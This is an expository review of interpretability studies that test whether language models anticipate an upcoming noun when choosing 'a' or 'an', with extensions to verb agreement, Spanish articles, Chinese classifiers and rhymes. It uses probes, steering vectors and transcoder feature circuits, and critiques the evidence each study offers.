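They collected the tokens that directly follow "a" or "an" in English Wikipedia. A token counted as vowel-initial if at least 95% of its occurrences followed "an", and as consonant-initial if at least 95% followed "a". They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, using only words like "apple" and "banana", whose first letter suggests the right article. The test words were exceptions like "hour" and "university", all of which a classifier that relied on the first letter would get wrong.

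| Model | Exceptions classified correctly | Accuracy of a new classifier after removing the direction | Accuracy expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41 of 41 | 40.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39 of 41 | 38.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 49 of 50 | 51.7% | 56.9% |

The classifier amounts to a single direction $\mathbf d$ in the space of embeddings. How far a token lies along $\mathbf d$ indicates which article it takes. The third column comes from a test of whether the information is anywhere else. Kim and Lee subtracted each embedding's component along $\mathbf d$,

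$$E' = E-(E\mathbf d)\mathbf d^{\top},$$

where $E$ is the matrix with one row per token, and trained a new classifier on what was left. It did worse than chance. A small non-linear network also stayed close to chance, so one number per token seems to carry nearly all of the distinction.

Kim and Lee call this a phonological direction, meaning one that encodes sound. But they took their labels from the articles "a" and "an", not from a pronouncing dictionary. "University" follows "a" in the training text of any English model, so a model that had learned only which article tends to precede each token would also pass the test on exceptions like this one.

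Training could also produce such a direction without any lookahead. In these three models, the embedding matrix is also the output matrix, which scores each token as a possible next word. After "an", the model must raise the scores of "hour" and "apple" and lower the score of "banana". A shared direction for words that follow "an" is an efficient way to do this, and it is useful when the article is already in the text.

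One of Kim and Lee's results is consistent with this doubt. When they asked the models whether an invented noun begins with a vowel sound, moving the noun's embedding along $\mathbf d$ changed the answers only weakly and inconsistently. Kim and Lee conclude that the information a model uses to write articles isn't reliably available when it answers questions about sound. Another possible explanation is that $\mathbf d$ encodes which article a word takes and little about its pronunciation. A direction that encodes either one would be enough to choose an article.

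### Invented tokens in a translation

To test whether the models use $\mathbf d$, Kim and Lee created tokens that differ in nothing else. For each model, they drew 500 random vectors $z$ from a distribution with the same mean and spread as the embeddings of real words. They removed the component along $\mathbf d$ and put back an amount $\alpha$ of their choice:

$$z(\alpha)=z-(z^{\top}\mathbf d)\,\mathbf d+\alpha\,\mathbf d$$

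The invented tokens were about as far from the average embedding as real words are, but not close to any particular word. Each one replaced the noun in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", which the model had to translate into English, starting with "I saw". Chinese has no counterpart to the choice between "a" and "an", so the source sentence didn't indicate which article to use.

The models preferred "a" with almost all of the 500 tokens when $\alpha$ was set to the average for consonant-initial words, and "an" with most of them when it was set to the average for vowel-initial words. The preference for "a" was stronger, probably because "a" is much more common in English.

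The noun is already in the prompt, so the model only has to find it and retrieve its component along $\mathbf d$. The experiment therefore shows that the models can apply a general pattern to a word they have been given, but leaves open whether they can anticipate a word that is not in the prompt.

Kim and Lee repeated the test in four other languages, fitting a new direction for each:

| Language | Model | What the direction distinguishes | Form that changes |
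|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | EXAONE-4.0-1.2B | nouns with and without a final consonant | eul / reul |
| Turkish | Trendyol-LLM-8B | nouns whose last vowel is front or back | -de, -te / -da, -ta |
| Italian | Minerva-7B | nouns whose first sounds call for "un" or "uno" | un / uno |
| French | Lucie-7B | nouns that begin with a vowel or a consonant | l' / le, la |

In each language, moving the token along the direction clearly shifted the model's top choice towards the matching form, although the models initially favoured different forms. In Korean and Turkish, the invented noun stood directly before the ending, in the translation already written, while in Italian and French it was available only in the English source sentence. The similar results suggest that applying such a pattern is a general ability, and that it works much the same whether the trigger comes before or after the form.

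### Forecasting the word after the article

For the next experiment, Kim and Lee used ordinary Wikipedia text, where the model has to anticipate the next word. Let $t$ be the position just before the article, such as "is" in the accountant sentence, and $t+1$ the position of the article. They trained a map from the hidden state at $t$ to an estimate of the final hidden state at $t+1$:

$$F_{\ell}(h_t^{\ell})=W_{\ell}h_t^{\ell}+\mathbf b_{\ell}$$

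The training did not require the two states to be identical. It required them to lead to similar predictions, by minimising

$$\sum_{w}P_{t+1}(w)\,\log\frac{P_{t+1}(w)}{Q_{\ell}(w)}$$

averaged over the examples. $P_{t+1}$ is the model's distribution over the word $w$ after the article, and $Q_{\ell}$ is the distribution that the model's output step produces from the map's estimate. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same. In the example, the map receives the state at "is" and has to reproduce what the model predicts after "is an".

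For each small model, they trained on 90,000 examples and tested on 10,000, with "a" and "an" equally common in the whole set. In the late layers, the map's five most probable words included the actual next word about 90% of the time.

As a control, Kim and Lee did the same with randomly chosen words in place of the article. In one example, the word was "atomic" in "subatomic particles", and the map had to predict "particles" from the position before "atomic". The maps did much worse with these words than with articles. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best rates were 81.8% for articles and 45.1% for random words. In French they were 94.8% and 57.0%, and in Italian 91.4% and 36.9%.

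These controls show that the map isn't just good at guessing the word after next anywhere in a text, but they don't show that the model makes a special forecast because the article depends on it. Most random words carry meaning that helps determine what comes next, while "a" adds very little. The word after "the" or "my" might be just as easy to forecast as the word after "a", even though "my" and written "the" don't change form to suit it. Comparing "a" with these words would better test whether agreement matters.

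Kim and Lee kept only examples where the model's top predictions matched the text, which also raises the success rate. Pal and colleagues' results suggest that this could make a large difference, since accuracy ranged from 26% to 95% depending on the model's confidence. The 90% rate therefore applies to places where the model is fairly confident, and is not the share of all articles for which a model has already predicted the noun.

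The same filter removes the cases that could best separate the explanations, such as those where the model's first choice is "a" but the text has "an". In these cases, the hidden state could contain the right noun without the model using it, or it could contain a different noun that takes "a".

### Mapping the direction back to flip the article

To test whether the forecast causes the article, Kim and Lee ran their map in reverse. They had constrained each matrix $W_{\ell}$ to be orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, and its transpose $W_{\ell}^{\top}$ undoes the map apart from the constant $\mathbf b_{\ell}$. They checked that the constraint did not reduce the map's best accuracy in the late layers.

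The direction $\mathbf d$ separates words that take "an" from words that take "a" at the output. Sending it back through the map gives a direction at the position before the article:

$$\mathbf s_{\ell}=\frac{W_{\ell}^{\top}\mathbf d}{\|W_{\ell}^{\top}\mathbf d\|}$$

They then replaced the hidden state's component along $\mathbf s_{\ell}$ and left everything else alone:

$$\tilde h_t^{\ell}=h_t^{\ell}-\big((h_t^{\ell})^{\top}\mathbf s_{\ell}\big)\mathbf s_{\ell}+\alpha\,\mathbf s_{\ell}$$

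If the model was about to write "a", they set $\alpha$ to the average for examples with "an", and vice versa. For each small model, they did this with 1,000 examples of each article and counted how often the model's first choice flipped.

| Model | Next word among the map's top five | Same, for random words | Article flipped by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models, English | about 90% | much lower | about 84–90% |
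| Llama-3.3-70B, English | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| Lucie-7B, French | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Minerva-7B, Italian | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

All the figures are for the layer that gave the best result, or one of the last layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, steering worked best at layer 78 of 80, where it changed "an" to "a" in 92.5% of cases and "a" to "an" in 79.7%. In the French model, it changed "le" or "la" to "l'" in 71.1% of cases and back in 78.7%. In Italian, the success rates for the two directions were almost equal. The larger models and the French and Italian ones have separate input and output matrices, so Kim and Lee fitted $\mathbf d$ to the output matrix for them. The method still worked, which shows that it doesn't depend on the input and output sharing a matrix, as they do in the small models.

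Kim and Lee conclude that the models forecast the next word and use its sound to choose the article. Steering certainly causes the article to flip, but it is less clear whether it does so through the noun's representation, because the map was trained on states in which the article was already present.

Suppose a model picks articles purely by co-occurrence. Just before the article, its hidden state contains a number that is positive when the model is about to write "an" and negative when it is about to write "a". The noun doesn't affect this number. In the training examples, the word after "an" always lies on one side of $\mathbf d$ and the word after "a" on the other, because of English grammar. A map trained on these examples would learn to turn the number into a position along $\mathbf d$, and its transpose would turn $\mathbf d$ back into the number. Steering along $\mathbf s_{\ell}$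 would then flip the article very reliably, even though the model's choice of article never depended on a noun.

The layers where steering worked fit this explanation. Kim and Lee could forecast the next word from the middle layers of the French and Italian models, but steering had a strong effect only in the last few layers, where a model finalizes the next token's score. They found the same order in English. But this order would also be expected if the model forecasts the noun first and converts the forecast into an article late, so we can't use the timing to choose between the two explanations.

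A researcher could test this by measuring how much $\mathbf s_{\ell}$ overlaps with the direction that raises the score of "an" relative to "a", and then steering with only the part that doesn't overlap. Kim and Lee describe neither this test nor a comparison with a random direction. They acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism through an added probe and have not identified the computations that implement it.

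The study's best-supported finding is that the word after the article can often be decoded before the article appears, in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and in three languages. The evidence that this word determines the article is weaker than the high flip rates suggest.

### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues intervened several tokens before the article to steer models towards particular nouns. Their 20 noun pairs are ten pairs used in both directions, such as "eye" and "heart", "elephant" and "whale", or "office" and "school". One noun in each pair takes "an" and the other takes "a". Both belong to the same general category, so the steering doesn't have to change the category.

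For each noun, they computed the steering vector from 13 questions that strongly suggest the noun and tested it on 5 more. They also wrote 7 neutral questions for each pair of nouns, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which could lead to either "an elephant" or "a whale". Every prompt began with two worked examples, one answered "a bicycle" and the other "an airplane", so that the model would reply with an article and a noun.

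The steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states for the two sets of questions:

$$s_{1\to2}=m\,\big(\bar x_{2}-\bar x_{1}\big),\qquad m=1.5$$

Here $\bar x_1$ could be the average hidden state for questions about eyes and $\bar x_2$ the average for questions about hearts, both at the same layer and position. Maar and colleagues add the vector to the hidden state of a new question at one position. They tried the last word of the question, the question mark and the line break after it, and for each model they kept the layer and position with the largest effect. The best position was usually the last word, but for the Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions it was the question mark.

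Steering from "eye" to "heart" made "heart" and "a" more frequent in the answers and "an" less frequent. Steering towards a noun that begins with a vowel made "an" more frequent and "a" less frequent. The pattern held in all 23 models, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters, including models far smaller than those that Hanna and Ameisen found to choose "an" reliably. On suggestive questions, steering left the target noun far less frequent than in answers to questions that suggest it. Maar and colleagues think that in such questions the plan is probably spread over several positions and layers, of which they changed just one. Steering worked better on neutral questions, especially in models trained to follow instructions.

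Because the change comes before the word "Answer", it can't directly raise the score of "a" at the output. Attention has to carry its effect to the position where the model predicts the article. This avoids the main problem with Kim and Lee's steering.

It brings a different problem, though, because questions about eyes and questions about hearts differ in topic as well as in likely answer. Suppose a model links the topic of seeing directly to "an" and the topic of blood directly to "a". Adding the vector would make a question about eyes look more like one about hearts, and the article would change to "a". A few words later, the model would use the same altered topic to predict "heart". This would produce both of the results that Maar and colleagues found, even if the noun had no influence on the article.

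Their result is therefore good evidence for forward planning, meaning that something at the end of the question affects a noun several tokens later. It is weaker evidence for backward planning, which requires the representation of the noun itself to affect the article. Better evidence could come from computing the vector from questions on many topics whose answers share only the noun, or from tracing the influence of individual features, as Hanna and Ameisen do with feature circuits.

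### Steering "is" and "are"

A smaller experiment by Maar and colleagues tested whether a steered answer could be just a consequence of the word before it. In one question, they told Gemma-3-27B that there were 7 keys but 4 were lost, and asked how many were left. The answer began with "Now there", so the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number. The correct answer was 1 for forty questions and 3 for another forty. The team steered the model at the question mark.

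| | Questions whose answer is 1 | Questions whose answer is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verb without steering | 97.5% | 100% |
| Correct number without steering | 98.4% | 100% |
| Verb changed by steering | 52.8% | 9.4% |
| Number changed by steering | 0% | 9.0% |

Steering from 1 towards 3 changed "is" to "are" in about half of the cases but never changed the number the model wrote. This suggests that the model does not derive its verb from a planned number, because steering should then have changed the number too. The vector may have carried only the information that the verb should be plural. Or it may have changed the planned number, and the model then redid the subtraction from the prompt when it wrote the answer.

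In the other direction, steering rarely had an effect, but when it did, the number usually changed as well. On the question about keys, the steered model wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. Maar and colleagues then put "is" into the answer without steering, and the model never went on to write "1". The verb alone therefore can't explain the cases where steering produced "1", so the vector must have carried some information about the number.

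That reasoning is neat, but it applies to very few questions. Maar and colleagues held back only ten for testing, and if the question about keys was one of them, it alone would account for nearly all of the 9.4%. They call the evidence suggestive.

### Why decoding alone is weak evidence

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) equates decodability with planning. Its probes receive the hidden states of a prompt, $H_x$, before the model has written any of its response $y$. They have to predict some property of the whole response, $g(y)$, such as its length:

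$$h_{\theta}(H_x)\to g(y)$$

If the predictions are better than trivial, the paper concludes that the model plans its response.

But a prompt often determines such properties without any planning by the model. A request for a short poem leads to a shorter response than a request for an essay, so a probe that could distinguish the two requests would predict the length fairly well, even if the model did not represent the response's length in advance. Similarly, a probe that detects the topic of bookkeeping can predict "accountant" whether or not the model uses that noun to choose "an".

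Hanna and Ameisen checked one of the paper's tasks, in which a model continues a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. They took the first sentences of 1,000 simple children's stories and recorded which animal each model chose. They kept only the four most common animals, which usually left 600 or more examples. Their probe, a small network with 64 hidden units, did nearly as well on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as on Llama-3 8B, but noticeably worse on the other Qwen3 models.

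They replaced the hidden states at every layer of the last position with those from a second prompt, which had led to a different animal. This swap also replaces whatever the probe had read at that position, and it ensures that the first word of the new sentence is the one the second prompt would have produced. Yet the intended animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%, so the model usually wrote the original one.

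The probe found information that predicted the animal, but that information didn't determine which animal the model wrote. For instance, a probe might have picked up that a story takes place near a pond, and the model could have used the same fact later to choose a frog.

The check left the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the first sentence of the story, and the model could still retrieve information from it. The model might therefore have planned the animal at an earlier position, or at several positions at once. Hanna and Ameisen nevertheless think planning is unlikely here, because the words that lead up to the animal would suit almost any animal. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage. Even the article depends on "small" rather than "fox", so a model that had planned the fox from the start would not have needed that plan to write "a".

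An article directly before its noun favours lookahead more, because the noun helps to predict the very next token. The failure with animals therefore doesn't imply that the forecasts Kim and Lee found are unused. It does show why a probe's success rate, even at 90%, can't settle whether a model uses what the probe decodes.

### How far ahead hidden states carry information

A probe can also mislead because it learns. If it is powerful enough, it may work out a property that the hidden state contains only in scattered pieces. *Internal Planning in Language Models* tries to avoid this by comparing a model's hidden states with one another. A separate network compresses all the hidden states of the text so far, except those in the last layer, into one of a limited number of codes. Another does the same for the final hidden state at a later position, from which the model predicts its next word.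 The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute the *mutual information*:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The shared information is zero if the two codes are unrelated, and it grows as knowing one tells more about the other. It also depends on which codes the compressing networks learn, so the paper compares values only within one experiment and does not treat any of them as a score for planning.

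The models were small, and each was trained from scratch on one task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the early hidden states had the most information about the next prediction, and about a fifth as much about the prediction ten tokens later. A larger model with 0.3 billion parameters showed the same fast decline.

By contrast, when models had to find a path through a graph with two intermediate points, their early hidden states contained more information about the second point than about the first. This resembles working backwards from the goal, as a person might. With four intermediate points, the amount of information stayed fairly high for all of them. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made little difference to these patterns.

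How far ahead the information reaches therefore depends on the task. Part of the decline in the grammar may come from the sentences themselves, because when many continuations are possible, no early hidden state can contain much information about the tenth token. Like a probe, mutual information also shows only that two states are related, not that the model uses the earlier one to prepare the later one.

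A horizon of a few tokens is enough for choosing between "a" and "an", because the choice depends on the next word. A German object several words before its verb would need a longer horizon, as would an article separated from its noun by two adjectives.

The paper also examined where a small model trained on ordinary web text stores information about the next word. Most of it was in the last layers and the most recent 16 tokens, and within those tokens mostly at the final position. This supports looking for the noun just before the article, as Kim and Lee did. But earlier positions and lower layers still contained some of the information, so changing the hidden state at a single position may leave part of the model's information about the noun intact.

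## Tracing how a planned noun selects its article

Researchers can change the article by steering a hidden state, but to learn how a likely noun leads to "a" or "an", they have to identify the parts of the model involved and trace how those parts affect one another.

### A neuron for "an"

In an early attempt, a team at a 2023 hackathon tried to find out how GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, decides when to write "an". They had trouble finding a prompt that made the smallest version write it, so they switched to GPT-2 Large. The prompt that worked described climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, then continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a 64% probability as the next word.

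The team then changed "apple" to "lemon", which made the model predict "a". They used *activation patching*, copying parts of the model's internal state from the "apple" run into the "lemon" run and measuring how much of the preference for "an" each part restored. Copying a single neuron (one of the thousands of intermediate numbers that a layer computes) in layer 31, near the end of the model, restored 50% of the difference between the scores of "an" and "a". Copying all of that layer's neurons restored about the same amount, 49%.

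This neuron is unusually easy to understand because its output points in much the same direction as the model's vector for "an", so it raises the score of "an" whenever it is active. Across about 10 million tokens of text, the more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction.

Something earlier in the model has to activate the neuron, and the team found only one clue about what does. In layer 26, attention brings information about "apple" to the position of "picked". Since "apple" is in the prompt, the model could have looked it up rather than anticipated it, or it could have linked apple trees directly to "an". The neuron would behave the same way in either case.

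In that collection of text, "an" occurred about 12,000 times but was the top prediction only about 1,500 times. The team concluded that the model underpredicts "an", perhaps because small models default to the more common "a". That may be true, but the count doesn't prove it. If the model correctly gave "an" a probability of 30% and "a" a probability of 60% at 40,000 positions, "an" would occur about 12,000 times without ever being the top prediction.

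### Transcoders and feature circuits

Hanna and Ameisen traced the chain back to the noun. To do this, they needed units that are easier to interpret than neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a second part, the *MLP* (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. A *transcoder* is an extra network that researchers train to imitate one MLP. It takes the MLP's input $\mathbf h$, turns it into a much longer list of numbers $\mathbf z$, and uses that list to estimate the MLP's output:

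$$\mathbf z=f(W_{enc}\mathbf h+\mathbf b_{enc}),\qquad \tilde{\mathbf h}'=W_{dec}\mathbf z+\mathbf b_{dec}$$

Here $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises errors in the estimate and large values in $\mathbf z$, so almost every entry of $\mathbf z$ is zero on any one input. Each entry is called a *feature*. The transcoders for Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, have 163,840 features per layer, enough that a single feature can represent something as narrow as accountants.

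To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens whose scores it directly raises or lowers. They can also change a feature's activation, for instance by setting it to zero, and add the resulting difference to the MLP's output while the model runs.

A *feature circuit* is a map of how the features affect one another and the output on one particular input. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method that Hanna and Ameisen use. It replaces every MLP with its transcoder and adds back the transcoder's error on that input, so the output stays the same. Then it freezes how much each position attends to every other position, along with the factors that rescale the hidden states. With these fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear, and the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

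$$w_{s\to t}=a_s\,\big(\mathbf e_t^{\top}J\,\mathbf d_s\big)$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is, $\mathbf d_s$ is the vector it adds to the MLP's output, $J$ is the frozen linear map between the two places, and $\mathbf e_t$ is the vector the target uses to read its input. The target can also be the score of a token such as "an".

Here is an example with invented numbers. An "accountant" feature has an activation of 2. Each unit of activation raises the score of "an" by 0.1 directly and adds 0.6 to the activation of a second feature, "say an". Each unit of "say an" raises the score of "an" by 1.5. The direct effect on "an" is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the indirect effect is 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8. If "an" had a probability of 60% against 40% for "a", switching off the "accountant" feature would lower it to about 17%. If the experimenter switched off "accountant" but held "say an" at its original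 value, the probability would fall only to about 55%.

Because the method freezes attention, the circuit can't show why the model attended to "financial records". Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce ends up in unlabeled error terms.

Hanna and Ameisen's circuit for the accountant sentence in Qwen-3 14B resembles the example. Features related to accountants are active at "is", along with features that raise the score of "acc", the first piece of "accountant". These activate features that promote the article "an".

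### How often the models choose the right form

In all three tasks, the model must produce a word that agrees with a later one. For "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen had Claude 4 Sonnet write descriptions of 108 professions and 350 concrete nouns, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each prompt began with one finished example, such as a sentence defining a therapist. The Spanish task had the same format. For example, "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is") should continue with "el pulpo" ("the octopus"). The task with "is" and "are" used subtraction problems about animals. With numbers from 1 to 9, eight of the 36 possible pairs leave one animal, so "is" should be right in about 80 of the 360 examples.

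They measured *recall* for each form, which is the share of examples needing that form in which it was the model's top prediction. A model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77% of the English nouns but have a recall of zero for "an".

| Task | Examples with the common form | Examples with the rarer form | Recall of the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | 353 | 105 | zero at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising through 4B and 8B, above 0.8 at 14B |
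| are / is | about 280 | about 80 | very low at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
| el / la | 223 | 188 | rises with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

The sizes are in billions of parameters. Every model did well on "a" and "are", and fairly well on "el". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models succeed consistently only from 14 billion parameters, a threshold that comes from the results for "an". The 8-billion-parameter model was already perfect on "is", but no model was perfect on "la".

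These models had been further trained to follow instructions. The versions without this training were slightly better at "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, but none up to 14 billion reached high recall on "is". The researchers suggest this is because sentences with "an" are closer to ordinary text, while instruction training includes a lot of mathematics.

### Switching the noun's features off and turning them up

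To test whether the noun affects the article, Hanna and Ameisen wrote a program to find the features for each expected noun. A feature counted if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either it raised the score of the noun (or its first piece) or the noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated it most.

Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had correctly chosen it. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where a model had wrongly chosen "a". The second result also held for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the link from noun to article already exists in models that often get the article wrong.

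Neither change had much effect in sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is the default and a model can write it without planning a particular noun. The causal evidence therefore covers fewer than a quarter of the English examples. When a model writes "a bookkeeper", it may be looking ahead and keeping the default because the noun doesn't require "an", or it may not be looking ahead at all.

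The circuits show the same asymmetry. More of the total influence passed through the noun's features when a model correctly wrote "an" than when it failed to. For "a", the difference was smaller and went the other way. The noun's features never carried a large share of the influence, which Hanna and Ameisen attribute to features that promote an article without favouring either form.

They ran two controls. The first changed an equal number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same position. Switching these off sometimes did harm, but turning them up never helped. The second tested whether the noun's features directly promote "an" at the output, as the GPT-2 neuron does. They changed the noun's features while holding all the others, such as "say an" in the example above, at their old values. The effects were much weaker, and turning the features up did harm as often as it helped.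 So the noun affects the article mostly through intermediate features. This better addresses the worry about Kim and Lee's steering, which may have acted directly on the article's score.

Topic may confound the evidence here, as it does in Maar and colleagues' steering. The program's second rule, which concerns the texts that activate a feature, can select features for a topic as well as for a noun. Hanna and Ameisen call one of the features in their example "accounting", and a direct link from that topic to "an" could produce the same result. Features that raise the score of "acc" are better evidence because they concern the coming word, but the experiment changed both kinds of feature together. Comparison with random features doesn't rule out a topic effect either, since few of them would be about accounting. A stricter control would replace the features for "accountant" with those for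 "bookkeeper", which keeps the topic but changes the article.

Hanna and Ameisen also amplified noun features from the article task while the models continued short children's stories. The noun often appeared, but "a" or "an" seldom came before it. They read this as further evidence that a noun feature doesn't raise the article's score by itself, which fits the second control. It also means that representing the noun isn't enough to make the model write the words that lead up to it. A story can introduce a noun with "the" or "my", or the amplified feature may be so strong that the model writes the noun immediately, with no article. In the accountant sentence, the context already calls for "a" or "an", so the noun only has to influence which one the model picks. It would be more informative to know how often the model chose the right article when it used one, but the published measure counts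 "a" and "an" together.

The middle-sized models seem to fail at least partly because they don't represent the noun strongly enough before writing the article. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had many noun features active when they correctly wrote "an" and far fewer when they didn't. The 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases, and the two smallest models had few in either.

### Whether "an accountant" is one stored unit

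A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that the model is planning. The model may treat "an accountant" as one long word that happens to take several tokens. The features for "accountant" would then promote "an" for the same reason that they promote "acc", because it begins a word the model has already recognised.

Hanna and Ameisen reply with the subtraction task, where a model is much less likely to have stored "is 1 dog left" as a unit. The results were still similar. Features for the number 1 were active before the verb and activated features that promote "is". Switching off the number features made "is" less likely, and turning them up made it more likely. As with the articles, the effects appeared only for the rarer form. They mostly disappeared when the other features were frozen, though less completely than for "an".

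The reply is fairly good, but the task has its own shortcut. The answer is 1 exactly when the two numbers in the problem are consecutive, such as 5 and 4, so a model could learn to write "is" after consecutive numbers without representing the answer. The effect of the features for 1 is evidence against this, if they represent the answer and not "a difference of one". Features for numbers above 3 were also rare, and Hanna and Ameisen can't tell whether the models lack them or the transcoders missed them.

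The objection also does not rule out lookahead. If a model has to recognise the unit "an accountant" before it can write "an", it is using a representation that includes the later noun, which is lookahead as defined here. But the ability would not be general, because the model would have learned each article and noun as a pair and would fail when an adjective came between them or when the noun was new.

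### What models write after the wrong article

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the models the right or the wrong form and let them continue, to test whether the small models fail because they don't know the noun.

The models mostly do know the word that should determine the article or verb. After the right article, the larger models wrote the expected noun more than 80% of the time, and the smaller ones did fairly often. In the subtraction task, every model wrote the right number after the right verb. The smallest models nearly always wrote the right number after the wrong verb too, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". They can evidently do the subtraction, but they don't use the result in time to choose the verb. A correct later word is therefore little evidence of how the model chose the earlier one.

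The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, by contrast, tended to write "1" after a wrong "is", even though the problem had another answer. This kept the sentence grammatical but made the number wrong. Maar and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma-3-27B, which never wrote "1" when they put "is" into its answer, so model size alone doesn't explain the behavior, though the prompts also differed.

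After a wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30 to 40% of the time, as in "a accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the plan for the noun is sometimes strong enough to override the article. But the model could also work out the noun again from the description "handles financial records", which is still in the text, and then the ungrammatical phrase would not be evidence of an earlier plan.

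### Spanish articles and Chinese classifiers

In Spanish, the circuits contained few noun features, and some of those were for the English word. For the sentence about the sea animal, for example, the model might represent "octopus" rather than "pulpo". English nouns have no gender, so an "octopus" feature could select "el" only if the model also connected it to the gender of "pulpo". Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features for both languages, but this had little effect on the article.

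They attribute this mainly to the shortage of features, and suggest that Qwen-3 is less capable in languages other than English and Chinese. But the models did get many Spanish articles right. They may have relied on direct links between descriptions and articles, as in the co-occurrence account, or they may have represented the noun in a way the transcoders missed. The Spanish task is the only one of these that involves grammatical gender. The best causal evidence comes from English sound and number, and we can't assume it carries over to gender.

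Hanna and Ameisen wrote only ten Chinese sentences because their knowledge of the language was limited. Each sentence called for a different classifier before an expected noun, such as "bedroom", "cocktail", "bird" or "painting". They found features for the nouns, but often no feature for the specific classifier. Features that promote classifiers in general were common.

For every combination of sentences, they then weakened the noun features in one and put in those from the other. If the bird's features replaced those for the cocktails, the model should write "zhī" (the classifier for birds) instead of "bēi" ("cup"). The share of cases with the expected classifier generally grew with model size, from 20% to 52.2%. This is a harder test than flipping "a" to "an", because the new features have to produce one particular form out of many. It is also closer to the stricter control described above,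 although the sentences still differ in topic as well as noun.

When Hanna and Ameisen froze the other features, the swap still worked about half as often. Some classifiers have meanings close to their nouns, and they think a noun feature can promote these directly. A feature for cocktails might raise the score of "cup" because drinks and cups go together. The noun would still affect the earlier word, but through its meaning rather than a learned rule about classifiers. The difference between models is also uncertain, because with so few sentences, a single unusual noun could move the result by several percentage points.

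### Why the estimates of the necessary size differ

Maar and colleagues report planning in all 23 of their models, starting at 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen find consistent success on "an" only at 14 billion. Much of the difference arises because the two studies count different things.

Hanna and Ameisen require "an" to be the model's top prediction, whereas Maar and colleagues steer the model towards a noun and check whether the frequency of "an" changes in the right direction. Suppose that steering a small model raises the probability of "an" from 10% to 30%, but "a" is still the top prediction. Maar and colleagues would count this as an effect of the planned noun, while Hanna and Ameisen would count it as a failure. The steering test can therefore detect an influence that is too weak to make "an" more likely than "a".

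Maar and colleagues also used easier questions. They started with 100 nouns and kept only questions that at least two of three small models had answered correctly. Their final set had 20 common nouns, and every prompt included an example with "an". Hanna and Ameisen used 458 nouns and one randomly chosen example in each prompt, most often with "a".

Seen this way, the two studies largely agree that models with 4 to 8 billion parameters have a working link from noun to article but don't use it reliably. The studies differ about the smallest models, in which Hanna and Ameisen found few noun features. Maar and colleagues' steering may change the topic as well as the noun, so the case for planning at that size is weaker. Even 14 billion parameters is small for a current model, and neither study gives a reason to expect the ability to shrink in larger ones.

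### Rhymes as a longer-distance comparison

In the tests so far, the article comes directly before its noun. Rhymes can test whether a model prepares for a word much further away. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too. This meets both conditions for planning over a distance of several words.

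Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3 with 985 opening lines and found much less of it. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually retrieved the rhyme sound only near the end of the second line, when features that detect the approaching line ending made it attend back to the first line. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models showed forward planning without clear backward planning.

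A few of the circuits contained a feature for one particular word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". Amplifying such features in ordinary prose sometimes made the model write the whole phrase. But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word, and changed the preceding words to fit it.

The largest models in Ma and Rui's study divide in a similar way. At around layer 30 of Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the line break. Five attention heads, the units that fetch information from other positions, are responsible for most of this shift. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the first line's last word keeps control of the rhyme. Replacing that word's hidden states at every layer produced the new rhyme in about three quarters of cases. These models can look up the rhyme when they need it, but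 a model choosing "an" can't look up "accountant", because that word isn't in the text yet.

Training also rewards lookahead more directly for articles than for rhymes, because looking ahead to the noun helps the model predict the next token. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn planning piecemeal for this sort of reason, starting with the cases that reduce their errors most. They found different circuits for articles and rhymes, and Maar and colleagues also found different attention heads for rhymes and answers to questions.

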